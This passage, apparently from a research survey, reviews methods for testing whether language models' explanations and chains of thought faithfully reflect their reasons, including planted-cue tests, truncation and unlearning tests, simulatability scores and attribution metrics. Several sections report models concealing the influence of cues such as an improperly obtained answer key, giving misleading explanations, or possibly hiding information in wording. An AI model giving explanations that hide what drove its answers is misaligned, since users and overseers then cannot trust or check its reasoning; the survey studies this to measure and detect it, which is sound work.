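| An answer key obtained without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the highest rate with the keyword search and the second-lowest with Claude. The keyword search accepted a phrase like "the professor believes", while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The choice of method also affects the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with keywords, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude, at 68.3%.

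The disclosure rate for influences on DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's cues were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. Disclosure rates are therefore hard to interpret outside the experiments that produced them.

A keyword count also found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the rate at which models acknowledged the cue in their reasoning but not in their answer ranged from 19.6% to 94.7%, and was not clearly related to the length of the reasoning. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer,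 so some may have left out the cue because they gave no reasons. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the cue.

### Damaging the reasoning

The tests so far compare an explanation with the effects of changing the input. Another approach is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

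First, they cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the model already gave its final answer after one sentence, the rest of the reasoning made no difference. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

They also replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so it was clearly using the written steps. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as in the first test.

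How much the answers depended on the reasoning was only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, chain of thought raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on it more than in any other task except AQuA.

Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of the reasoning did not come just from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Rewording the reasoning left performance about the same, which suggests that the model was not hiding information in its choice of words.

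Lanham and colleagues found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, whereas Siegel and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models were more faithful. Both results can be true because the studies measured different properties, which Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the written reasoning) and explanatory faithfulness (whether the text mentions the factors that influenced the answer). A strong model may be able to answer without its written reasoning, so damaging the text does not change the answer, but the text can still mention those factors.

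An answer that follows the altered text doesn't prove faithfulness either. In the check that Dhaini and colleagues used, the model edits its own explanation to support another label. A model that always follows the text in its prompt would always pass this check.

Deleting a step from the text also doesn't remove the underlying knowledge from the model's parameters, so the model can still use it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the knowledge itself. They adjust part of the model's parameters until one sentence of the chain of thought becomes less likely, then ask the changed model for its answer without letting it reason first. They count the chain of thought as faithful if removing at least one step this way changes the answer. A finer measure is how much removing each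 step shifts the probability of the original answer.

They tried this on four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and it often changed the answer. General test scores barely changed, and about 95% to 99% of answers to unrelated questions from the same dataset stayed the same. In a separate study, people did not find the most influential steps especially plausible as support for the answer.

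Tutek and colleagues regard their score as a lower bound. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have another way to reach the answer. Side effects of unlearning could also raise the score. If unlearning one step changes 3% of unrelated answers, a chain of five steps has about a 14% chance of at least one accidental change, assuming the steps are independent.

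### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object to the cue tests because an explanation that omits a cue may only be incomplete. They support this objection with experiments on chains of thought that failed such a test, most of them from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Many of these chains of thought passed other tests. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in up to 60% for one model. In the unlearning test, at least half of the usable cases from Llama-3.2-3B contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

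Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B at $k = 16$ but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. When the cue was an answer key in the metadata or black squares marking an option, more samples hardly raised it. They take the rise as evidence that the chains of thought are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since more samples should not raise the chance for a truly unfaithful model.

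This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each sample has a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, then 16 samples have a 90% chance of containing at least one mention. A user normally reads one explanation, which would omit the cue 87% of the time. The language model that judged the samples was also unreliable: only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. More samples also raise the chance of at least one false report. The researchers repeated the dots and unlearning tests on cases that contained none of the cue's words, with the same results, but those checks do not address the sampling experiment.

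Their last experiment separates two routes by which a cue can affect an answer. Let $p(x, z)$ be the probability of the suggested answer given question $x$ and reasoning $z$. Let $x'$ be the question with the cue, and $z'$ the reasoning that the model writes after seeing it. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x', z) - p(x, z), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, z') - p(x, z),$$

averaged over the questions. With the professor cue, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, even though $z'$ never mentioned the professor. The reasoning was therefore not just decoration added to an answer that the model had already settled on.

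This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such reasoning plays no part in the answer, but it doesn't help the reader much. Suppose a professor's guess leads the model to write an argument for option B, and the argument then leads it to choose B. The argument did affect the answer, but the reader cannot tell that the model would have argued for something else without the guess. The explanation still fails the standard of Barez and colleagues, who require an explanation to disclose all critical causes. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the cue test measures only whether a model reports one known influence, but the omission matters to a reader who wants to know about that influence, whatever we call it.

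### When models stop following cues

A cue test can use only the cases where the cue changes the answer. In the example with 1,000 questions, 200 changed answers give a disclosure rate of 25% with a margin of error of about 6 points. If a better model changed only 10 answers, the margin would be about 27 points, and those 10 cases might be unusual. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They argue that tests based on fooling a model, or on catching errors in its reasoning, will stop working as models improve. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

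How far this has gone depends on the cue. In Young's study, moving the suggested answer to the first position changed only 186 answers in nearly 6,000 runs, too few for a useful comparison between 12 models. But averaged across all cues, at least a fifth of every model's answers changed, so cues still affected open-weight models often enough to study in early 2026. Stronger cues can also change more answers, although a model that openly follows an official-looking answer key may be less open about subtler influences.

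Explanations from a model that rightly ignores cues don't need to mention them, but they may still be unfaithful in other ways. One way to test for this is to change facts that *should* affect the answer, such as a patient's symptoms, because even a perfect model has to respond to those. Mayne and colleagues do this with real records, and score an explanation by how much it helps an observer predict the model's answer to the changed question.

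## Testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior

Someone who knows why a model gave an answer should be able to predict some of its other answers. In a simulation test, a simulator (a person or another model) predicts a model's answers with and without its explanation. The simulatability gain is how much the explanation raises the simulator's accuracy. Researchers can run this test without knowing the model's real reasons, because they compare the predictions with the model's actual answers.

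### Correcting for leaked answers

In the simplest version, the simulator predicts the same answer that the explanation is about. This is often too easy because the explanation reveals the label, a problem called label leakage. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that about 85% of human explanations in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI leak the label. They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since good explanations often leak, but they wanted a score that also depends on whether explanations help when they don't leak.

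Their simulator was a T5 model. During its training, they sometimes left out the input or the explanation, so that it learned to predict from both together or from either one alone. For each item $i$, let $g_i$ be 1 if adding the explanation to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted score, or LAS, gives the two groups equal weight:

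$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{leaking}} g_i + \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-leaking}} g_i\right),$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the groups.

Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 20 lower it by 10 points. The plain average is a gain of $0.8 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 10 = 14$ points. The adjusted score is only $(20 - 10)/2 = 5$ points, because it gives the 20 explanations that don't leak the same total weight as the 80 that do.

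Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those from four systems built on T5. The table shows the adjusted score, in points, and the simulator's accuracy, in percent, when it had both the input and the explanation.

| Who explains | LAS, SNLI | Accuracy, SNLI | LAS, CoS-E | Accuracy, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 | 98.4 | 14.7 | 90.1 |
| One model, explaining without seeing its answer | −15.8 | 93.7 | −7.1 | 81.1 |
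| One model, explaining its answer | 4.3 | 100.0 | −1.3 | 92.3 |
| One model explains, another then answers | 0.6 | 93.9 | 3.8 | 82.2 |
| One model explains every option, another then chooses | 6.7 | 99.8 | 10.3 | 88.5 |

On CoS-E, the system with the highest simulator accuracy had an adjusted score slightly below zero, so its explanations seem to help the simulator mainly by leaking the model's answer. BLEU did not track the adjusted score either.

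The equal weighting can let a small, unusual group of explanations determine half the score. If 97% of explanations leak, each non-leaking one counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. This is probably why some margins of error on SNLI exceed four points either way. The simulator is also an imperfect substitute for a person. When three of the researchers took its place on 600 items, their judgments of leakage correlated with the simulator's at 0.53, but the scores for individual items correlated at only 0.29. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations rose with leakage and were largely unrelated to the adjusted score.

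### Predicting answers to other questions

Leakage matters less if the simulator has to predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). In one of their examples, GPT-4 says it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but GPT-4 says pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation is sensible but misleads the reader about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

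For each explanation, language models wrote six to ten related questions. Annotators then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, using their own knowledge to fill gaps. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, since pigs are omnivores, but "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks. The researchers dropped questions for which the explanation implied no answer. Let $C$ be the set that remains, $h_z(x')$ the answer that explanation $z$ implies for question $x'$, and $y(x')$ the model's actual answer. Then

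$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x' \in C} \mathbb{1}\left[h_z(x') = y(x')\right],$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{the average similarity between two questions in } C.$$

If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 83%. An explanation is more general when it applies to a wider variety of questions. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork", but that doesn't make it more precise. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between precision and generality.

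They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. Explanations that came before the answer were no more precise overall than those that came after it. As a check, they forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect explanations that don't reflect the model's views.

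Precision was also almost unrelated to plausibility. When people rated the four explanations that the two models gave for the same question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was between 0.01 and 0.02, while the raters' correlation with each other was about 0.38. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people like may not make the explanations more precise. The crowd ratings in the LAS study support a similar conclusion, but the near-zero correlation may understate the relationship. Only about 59% of the generated questions were usable, so the precision of a single StrategyQA explanation is based on roughly six yes-or-no answers, and that much noise would hide a modest relationship.

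### Open-ended text

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an explanation predicts some of the content of a summary or a piece of advice, since nobody can predict the exact wording. GPT-4 Turbo splits each explanation into small units, such as "include the key event" and "include quotes", and writes new inputs that the units should apply to. A new input is usable if it contains every unit. Precision is the share of units that appear in the model's new output.

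They applied this to summaries of news articles and to answers to medical questions from a Taiwanese website. For the medical questions, they separated facts about the patient, which had to appear in the new input, from suggestions, which had to appear in the new answer. Annotators checked the results for GPT-4 Turbo:

| | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |
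| Usable new inputs | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Precision, explanation first | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explanation afterwards | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality | about 0.5 | 0.20–0.26 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models are better at explaining tasks that depend on a skill, such as picking out the main points of an article, than tasks that depend on knowledge. Medical advice, for example, depends on knowledge and can change completely with one extra detail. If someone who gets chest pain during exercise adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the best advice may be to stop the supplement, even though the model's earlier explanation was a fair account of its original advice.

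The high scores for news may also be less impressive than they look. The prompt told the model to keep its explanations abstract and not to mention the article's topic. Almost any news summary includes the key event, so a reader could have predicted that without an explanation. The study didn't measure how well people could predict the content unaided, and neither did Chen and colleagues in their main results.

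### A comparison with no explanation

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) included that comparison in *ALMANACS*. They point out that if a model usually gets calculus questions right, a text that teaches calculus will help a simulator predict its answers while revealing nothing about the model. Their benchmark therefore uses yes-or-no questions without objective answers, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and hiring. GPT-4 acted as the simulator. It saw ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations, then estimated how likely the model was to answer yes to a new question, for which it saw no explanation.

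The explanations didn't improve GPT-4's predictions. With self-explanations, its average error (a KL divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions) stayed at 0.10 for one model and rose from 0.08 to 0.10 for another. Three other kinds of explanation, including lists of the words the model attended to most, did no better on average. GPT-4 could use a good explanation, since a vague but accurate description of an artificial model with known rules cut its error from 0.54 to 0.30. The problem is more likely that the explanations came from small models of 2023, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

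### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues got a much more positive result from 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their simulators saw a question, the model's answer to it and a slightly different question, and predicted the new answer with and without the model's explanation. Since a simulator that is already accurate has less room to improve, they divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

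$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise simulators' accuracy from 0.80 to 0.87, the normalized gain is $0.07/0.20 = 0.35$, or 35% of the possible improvement. The same seven-point increase from 0.60 would give 0.175. A negative value means simulators do better without the explanations.

Six of the seven datasets are tables of records, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The models predicted, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether someone earned over $50,000 in 1994 or whether an employee would soon leave. For each record, the researchers found another in the same table that differed in one or two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers took 1,000 pairs from each dataset and averaged the results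 over five simulators.

Explanations helped simulators predict the behavior of all 18 models. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, the simulators' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of 34.7%. Gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but not among commercial models, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer reasoning made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanation in the final response was more useful to simulators than the chain of thought, which was about five times as long.

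Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model that sometimes changes its answer to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. To measure this effect, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer each question many times, then calculated the score of an ideal simulator that always predicts the model's most common answer. This simulator would reach a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual gains of 35.6% and 34.9%. The explanations therefore provided about 46% of the attainable improvement for Qwen and 38% for Gemma.

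### Misleading explanations

An explanation counts as highly misleading in this study if all five simulators predict the wrong answer after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases across the models compared. The term is slightly too strong, because the count includes cases where the simulators would also have been wrong without the explanation.

In one scenario from Moral Machines, a car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also gave a principle against actively causing harm, then chose against it after the same swap. The explanations gave readers no reason to expect either reversal, though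 each could be due to chance because each model answered each version only once.

Another case involves a white, never-married woman in a managerial job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that she earned over $50,000 and gave her occupation as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with otherwise identical features. Its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but because both changed, we can't tell which of them mattered. This case was not typical of the income data, where misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use complicated factors, and are not hiding social bias.

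### Swapping in another model's explanation

Any reasonable explanation might help a simulator, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They also excluded simulators from the explaining model's family, in case simulators make better use of text from their own family. The table shows the normalized gain for up to three of the best models in each family.

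| Family | Own explanation | Another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

One example shows where the difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee on a low salary would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Claude's stressed that her salary was low for someone of her age and education. A second employee had more education and had been there longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's answer about the second employee correctly when given that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

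Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs doesn't have. The advantage is consistent and also appears in the Gemma models, which don't write hidden reasoning they could consult. But 88% to 95% of the benefit remained after the swap, so most of it doesn't depend on self-knowledge.

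The remainder can also be read more modestly. The substitute explanations came from models justifying their own answers, and those models had not studied the model whose behavior the simulators were predicting. An observer who had seen hundreds of that model's answers might explain them better and remove the difference. A model may also explain itself slightly better because the same beliefs shape both its answers and its explanations. If Claude generally associates low pay with resignations, it will tend to mention pay in its explanations and rely on it in its answers, even if it has no access to what produced a particular answer.

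### From prediction to faithfulness

Mills and colleagues argue that a fully faithful and complete explanation would let a simulator predict the model's behavior, so simulatability is necessary for an explanation to have both properties. But it is not sufficient. Suppose a model predicts income from occupation, but its explanation cites education. Occupation and education are often correlated in real records, so a simulator who believes the explanation will often make the right prediction for the wrong reason. Using natural data avoids strange inputs but preserves such correlations.

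Explanations can also help by making simulators less likely to predict that the model's answer will change. Without explanations, the simulators in Mayne and colleagues' study predicted too many changes. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the simulator. Explanations cut this to 12% to 20%. A firm justification of the original answer could have this effect even if it were invented, which may be one reason why other models' explanations worked nearly as well.

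Conversely, a faithful explanation may not help predict a model's behavior. In one dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because the question required a choice. That may be true, but a simulator can't use it to predict which side the model will choose. To check the explanation, researchers would have to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers varied.

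The size of the gain depends on which model or person makes the predictions. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a simulator from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. Qwen3-32B also gained more relative to its room for improvement (34%, against 23% for Gemini 3 Flash). The headline figures would probably be lower with stronger simulators. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a similar pattern on StrategyQA, where explanations raised a weaker simulator's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by 15, while human participants gained only two.

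The results also depend on which new questions are used. Hong and Roth rewrote questions in several ways, such as replacing a key term or changing "all" to "some". Replacing a term most often produced the largest gain with the weaker simulator, but changing words like "all" was among the most effective changes with the stronger one. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a simulator's success as a training reward and reported an improvement of 35 points on questions with planted cues but 2 points on more general variations. In Mayne and colleagues' data, the normalized gain shrank as the records became less alike. It averaged 42.8% across models on diabetes records but 6.0% on Moral Machines. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, it was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, both of which had scored around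 35% in the main experiment.

An average gain can also hide many cases where explanations made predictions worse. If accuracy rises by 10 points, explanations may have corrected 10 predictions out of 100 and made none wrong, or corrected 25 and made 15 correct ones wrong. Gemma 3 12B had a normalized gain of 33.7% overall, but −30.4% on Moral Machines, which involves life-and-death choices. There, simulators predicted the model's next choice less accurately with its explanations than without them.

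## Whether the faithfulness tests work

Faithfulness tests are hard to check because nobody knows a model's true reasons, so there is nothing to compare the test results against. Lyu and colleagues observe that most studies use only one test, so their results are often incompatible.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the existing tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Tests that insert a word, plant a cue or damage the reasoning only compare the model's outputs with each other, not with the process inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and explanations through separate parts of the network that happen to agree.

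They also ran seven existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On e-SNLI, between 1% and 58% of Llama 2 7B's chains of thought counted as faithful, depending on the test. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, got 100% on two tests and 0% on three others because it almost never changed its answer, whatever the researchers did to the prompt. An unchanged answer counts as faithful if they planted a cue or reworded the reasoning, and as unfaithful if they cut the reasoning short, put a mistake in it or replaced it with dots. Dhaini and colleagues found a similar disagreement between two other measures when they chose examples for prompts.

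The argument is stronger against passing scores than against failures. If a planted cue changes the answer, an explanation that denies the cue's influence is wrong, whichever parameters were involved. But a model may pass because it is hard to sway, like GPT-2, so the percentages are weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general. *Position* (2026) also classes the faithfulness of chains of thought as a form of self-consistency, but treats it as worth training for.

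### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that drive the answer with those that drive the explanation. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each input word's Shapley value for the answer's probability, by masking different sets of words.
2. Divide each value by the sum of all their absolute values, which gives the word's share $a_j$ of the total influence.
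3. Do the same for each of the $T$ words in the explanation, and average the results to get a share $c_j$ for each input word.
4. Compare the two lists of shares by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

If $\phi_j^t$ is the Shapley value of input word $j$ for the explanation's word $t$, then

$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad \text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j c_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}.$$

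If "guitar", "stage" and "asleep" have shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the label "contradiction", but 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the explanation "a guitarist on stage is awake", the score is 0.48. Measured averages were much lower, mostly between −0.2 and 0.25. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the base versions, and scores showed no clear trend with model size.

CC-SHAP doesn't look inside the model either. It masks input words and records how the output probabilities change, so Parcalabescu and Frank accept that it too measures self-consistency, and claim only that it is a step closer to measuring faithfulness. It also ignores the explanation's meaning. A model that treats "asleep" as a sign of contradiction could write "a man playing guitar is not asleep", which relies heavily on the same word but hides the shortcut. A faithful explanation can also score low,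 because some input words are needed just to form a sentence. Parcalabescu and Frank hold that an explanation can be faithful only if the input words contribute to it and to the prediction in similar shares, which seems too strong.

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used two faster methods, LIME and layer integrated gradients, to estimate each word's influence. This let them analyse about 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. LIME masks random words and fits a simple model to the results. Layer integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes gradually from blank to the real one.

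Admoni and colleagues also replaced cosine similarity with a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the words by influence. Llama 3.1 8B wrote five explanations for each of its ECQA answers. With LIME, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.077 for the worst of the five to 0.087 for the best, while the rank correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.32. They conclude that the rank correlation is more reliable. Its wider spread makes explanations easier to rank, but doesn't show that it is more reliable, because a noisier measure would also have a wider spread.

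The two ways of estimating influence hardly agree. They ranked the same explanation first out of five in about 20% of cases, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings would give the same figures, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. When the researchers trained models to prefer the explanations that scored best with one method, scores with the other barely improved. Any claim that an explanation relies on the same words as the answer therefore depends on how researchers measured reliance.

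### Planting a known reason

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) edits models to give them a known reason for an answer, so that it is clear which explanation is right. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", one version of a model is edited to have the false information that Berlin is the capital of France, and another that London is. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

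A good metric should give the matching explanation the higher score. Let $F(u_i)$ be the metric's score for the matching explanation in pair $i$, and $F(v_i)$ its score for the mismatched one, both computed on the same edited model. Zaman and Srivastava define causal diagnosticity over $n$ pairs as

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad d_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(u_i) > F(v_i) \\ 0.5 & \text{if } F(u_i) = F(v_i) \\ 0 & \text{if } F(u_i) < F(v_i). \end{cases}$$

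A metric that gives random scores gets 0.5 on average.

They used four tasks. The fact-checking task has yes-or-no questions like the one about Paris. In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". In one version, the edit has moved the capital elsewhere, so the model has to rely on Paris being a city in France. In object counting, the edits change which category an object belongs to. The multi-step task has questions such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. An edit can change the number of Khan's children from sixteen to seven or eleven without changing the answer, since Caesar had three.

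The table shows scores for seven metrics, with Qwen 2.5 7B before the slash and Gemma 2 9B after it. CC-SHAP appears twice because it works on both kinds of explanation. The simulatability metric uses a smaller model as the simulator.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation after the answer* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
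| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Inserting words | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| *Chain of thought* | | | | |
| Cutting it short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
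| Rewording it | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Every metric failed to beat chance significantly in at least one of the eight settings. Rewording was the most dependable, beating chance significantly in five settings, though its best score was only 0.61. On the multi-step task, no metric was significantly better than chance. The dots test averages 0.49 in these results, and its one high score comes from Qwen on fact-checking, although Zaman and Srivastava call it the best overall in their abstract.

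### Ties and artificial reasons

The scores near zero are probably due to ties, because a yes-or-no metric usually gives both explanations in a pair the same result. The formula should give each tie half a point, so a metric that always tied would score 0.5. The word-insertion test could then score 0.00 only by ranking the wrong explanation higher in every pair, so the published scores seem to count ties as failures.

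Suppose a yes-or-no metric rates the right explanation higher in 5 pairs out of 100, rates the wrong one higher in 1 and ties on the other 94. It scores 0.52 if ties get half credit and 0.05 if they get none. The metric is of little use for ranking explanations, but it isn't worse than guessing. Ties also affect the paper's finding that graded scores work better than yes-or-no verdicts. On fact-checking with Qwen, the dots test got 0.82 in its graded form and 0.01 in its yes-or-no form, a gap that ties could largely explain.

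The planted reasons may also not closely resemble natural ones. In the main experiments, the "edit" is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to accept a new fact, and the explanations are ready-made sentences that repeat this fact. A model's ordinary reasons may involve many factors at once and need not all appear in a single sentence of the prompt.

Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by testing whether the edited model gave the matching explanation a higher probability than the mismatched one. It nearly always did so on fact-checking, but less than half the time on the analogies, perhaps because the models had learned the real capitals too well for the edits to work. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.94 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on the analogies are therefore hard to interpret. This check also points to a weakness in the whole method. If we used the explanation's probability as a metric,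 it would score close to 1 on fact-checking, higher than all seven metrics, even though it doesn't measure whether the answer depended on the stated reason.

The results also change with the setup. When Zaman and Srivastava edited Qwen's parameters instead of its prompt, the dots test's score on fact-checking fell from 0.82 to 0.46. The score was 0.48 when they kept the prompt edits but let the model write its own explanations. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the fact-checking scores from the two editing methods, and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. But this correlation comes from the two metrics that scored near zero both times. Among the other six scores, it is about −0.4.

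### Training on one metric and measuring the others

If two metrics measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should also improve its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a procedure called FaithMATE. They sampled several chains of thought for each question and scored them with one metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and evaluated the trained model with the other metrics.

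The researchers compared contextual and parametric metrics on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Contextual metrics change the text, for instance by cutting the reasoning short. The parametric metric, the unlearning test, changes the model itself. The researchers left out planted cues because the results depend so much on how one counts acknowledgements.

Training on the parametric metric improved the contextual scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training on a contextual metric improved the parametric score in 40 of 48. The contextual metrics agreed less with each other. Training on one improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons, where about half might be expected if the metrics were unrelated. Training on the mistake test lowered the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases. Some conflict follows from the tests' design, because a model scores higher on three of the contextual tests if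 it changes its answer when the text changes, but higher on the rewording test if it keeps its answer.

In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B was asked for a good strategy to improve health. Before the training, it chose a spa trip but wrote that spas mainly offer aesthetic services or stress reduction, which might not improve health. After the training, it chose the same answer and wrote that a spa trip involves rest, which the question's background fact describes as healthy. The explanation now supports the answer, but this doesn't prove that it gives the model's actual reason for the choice.

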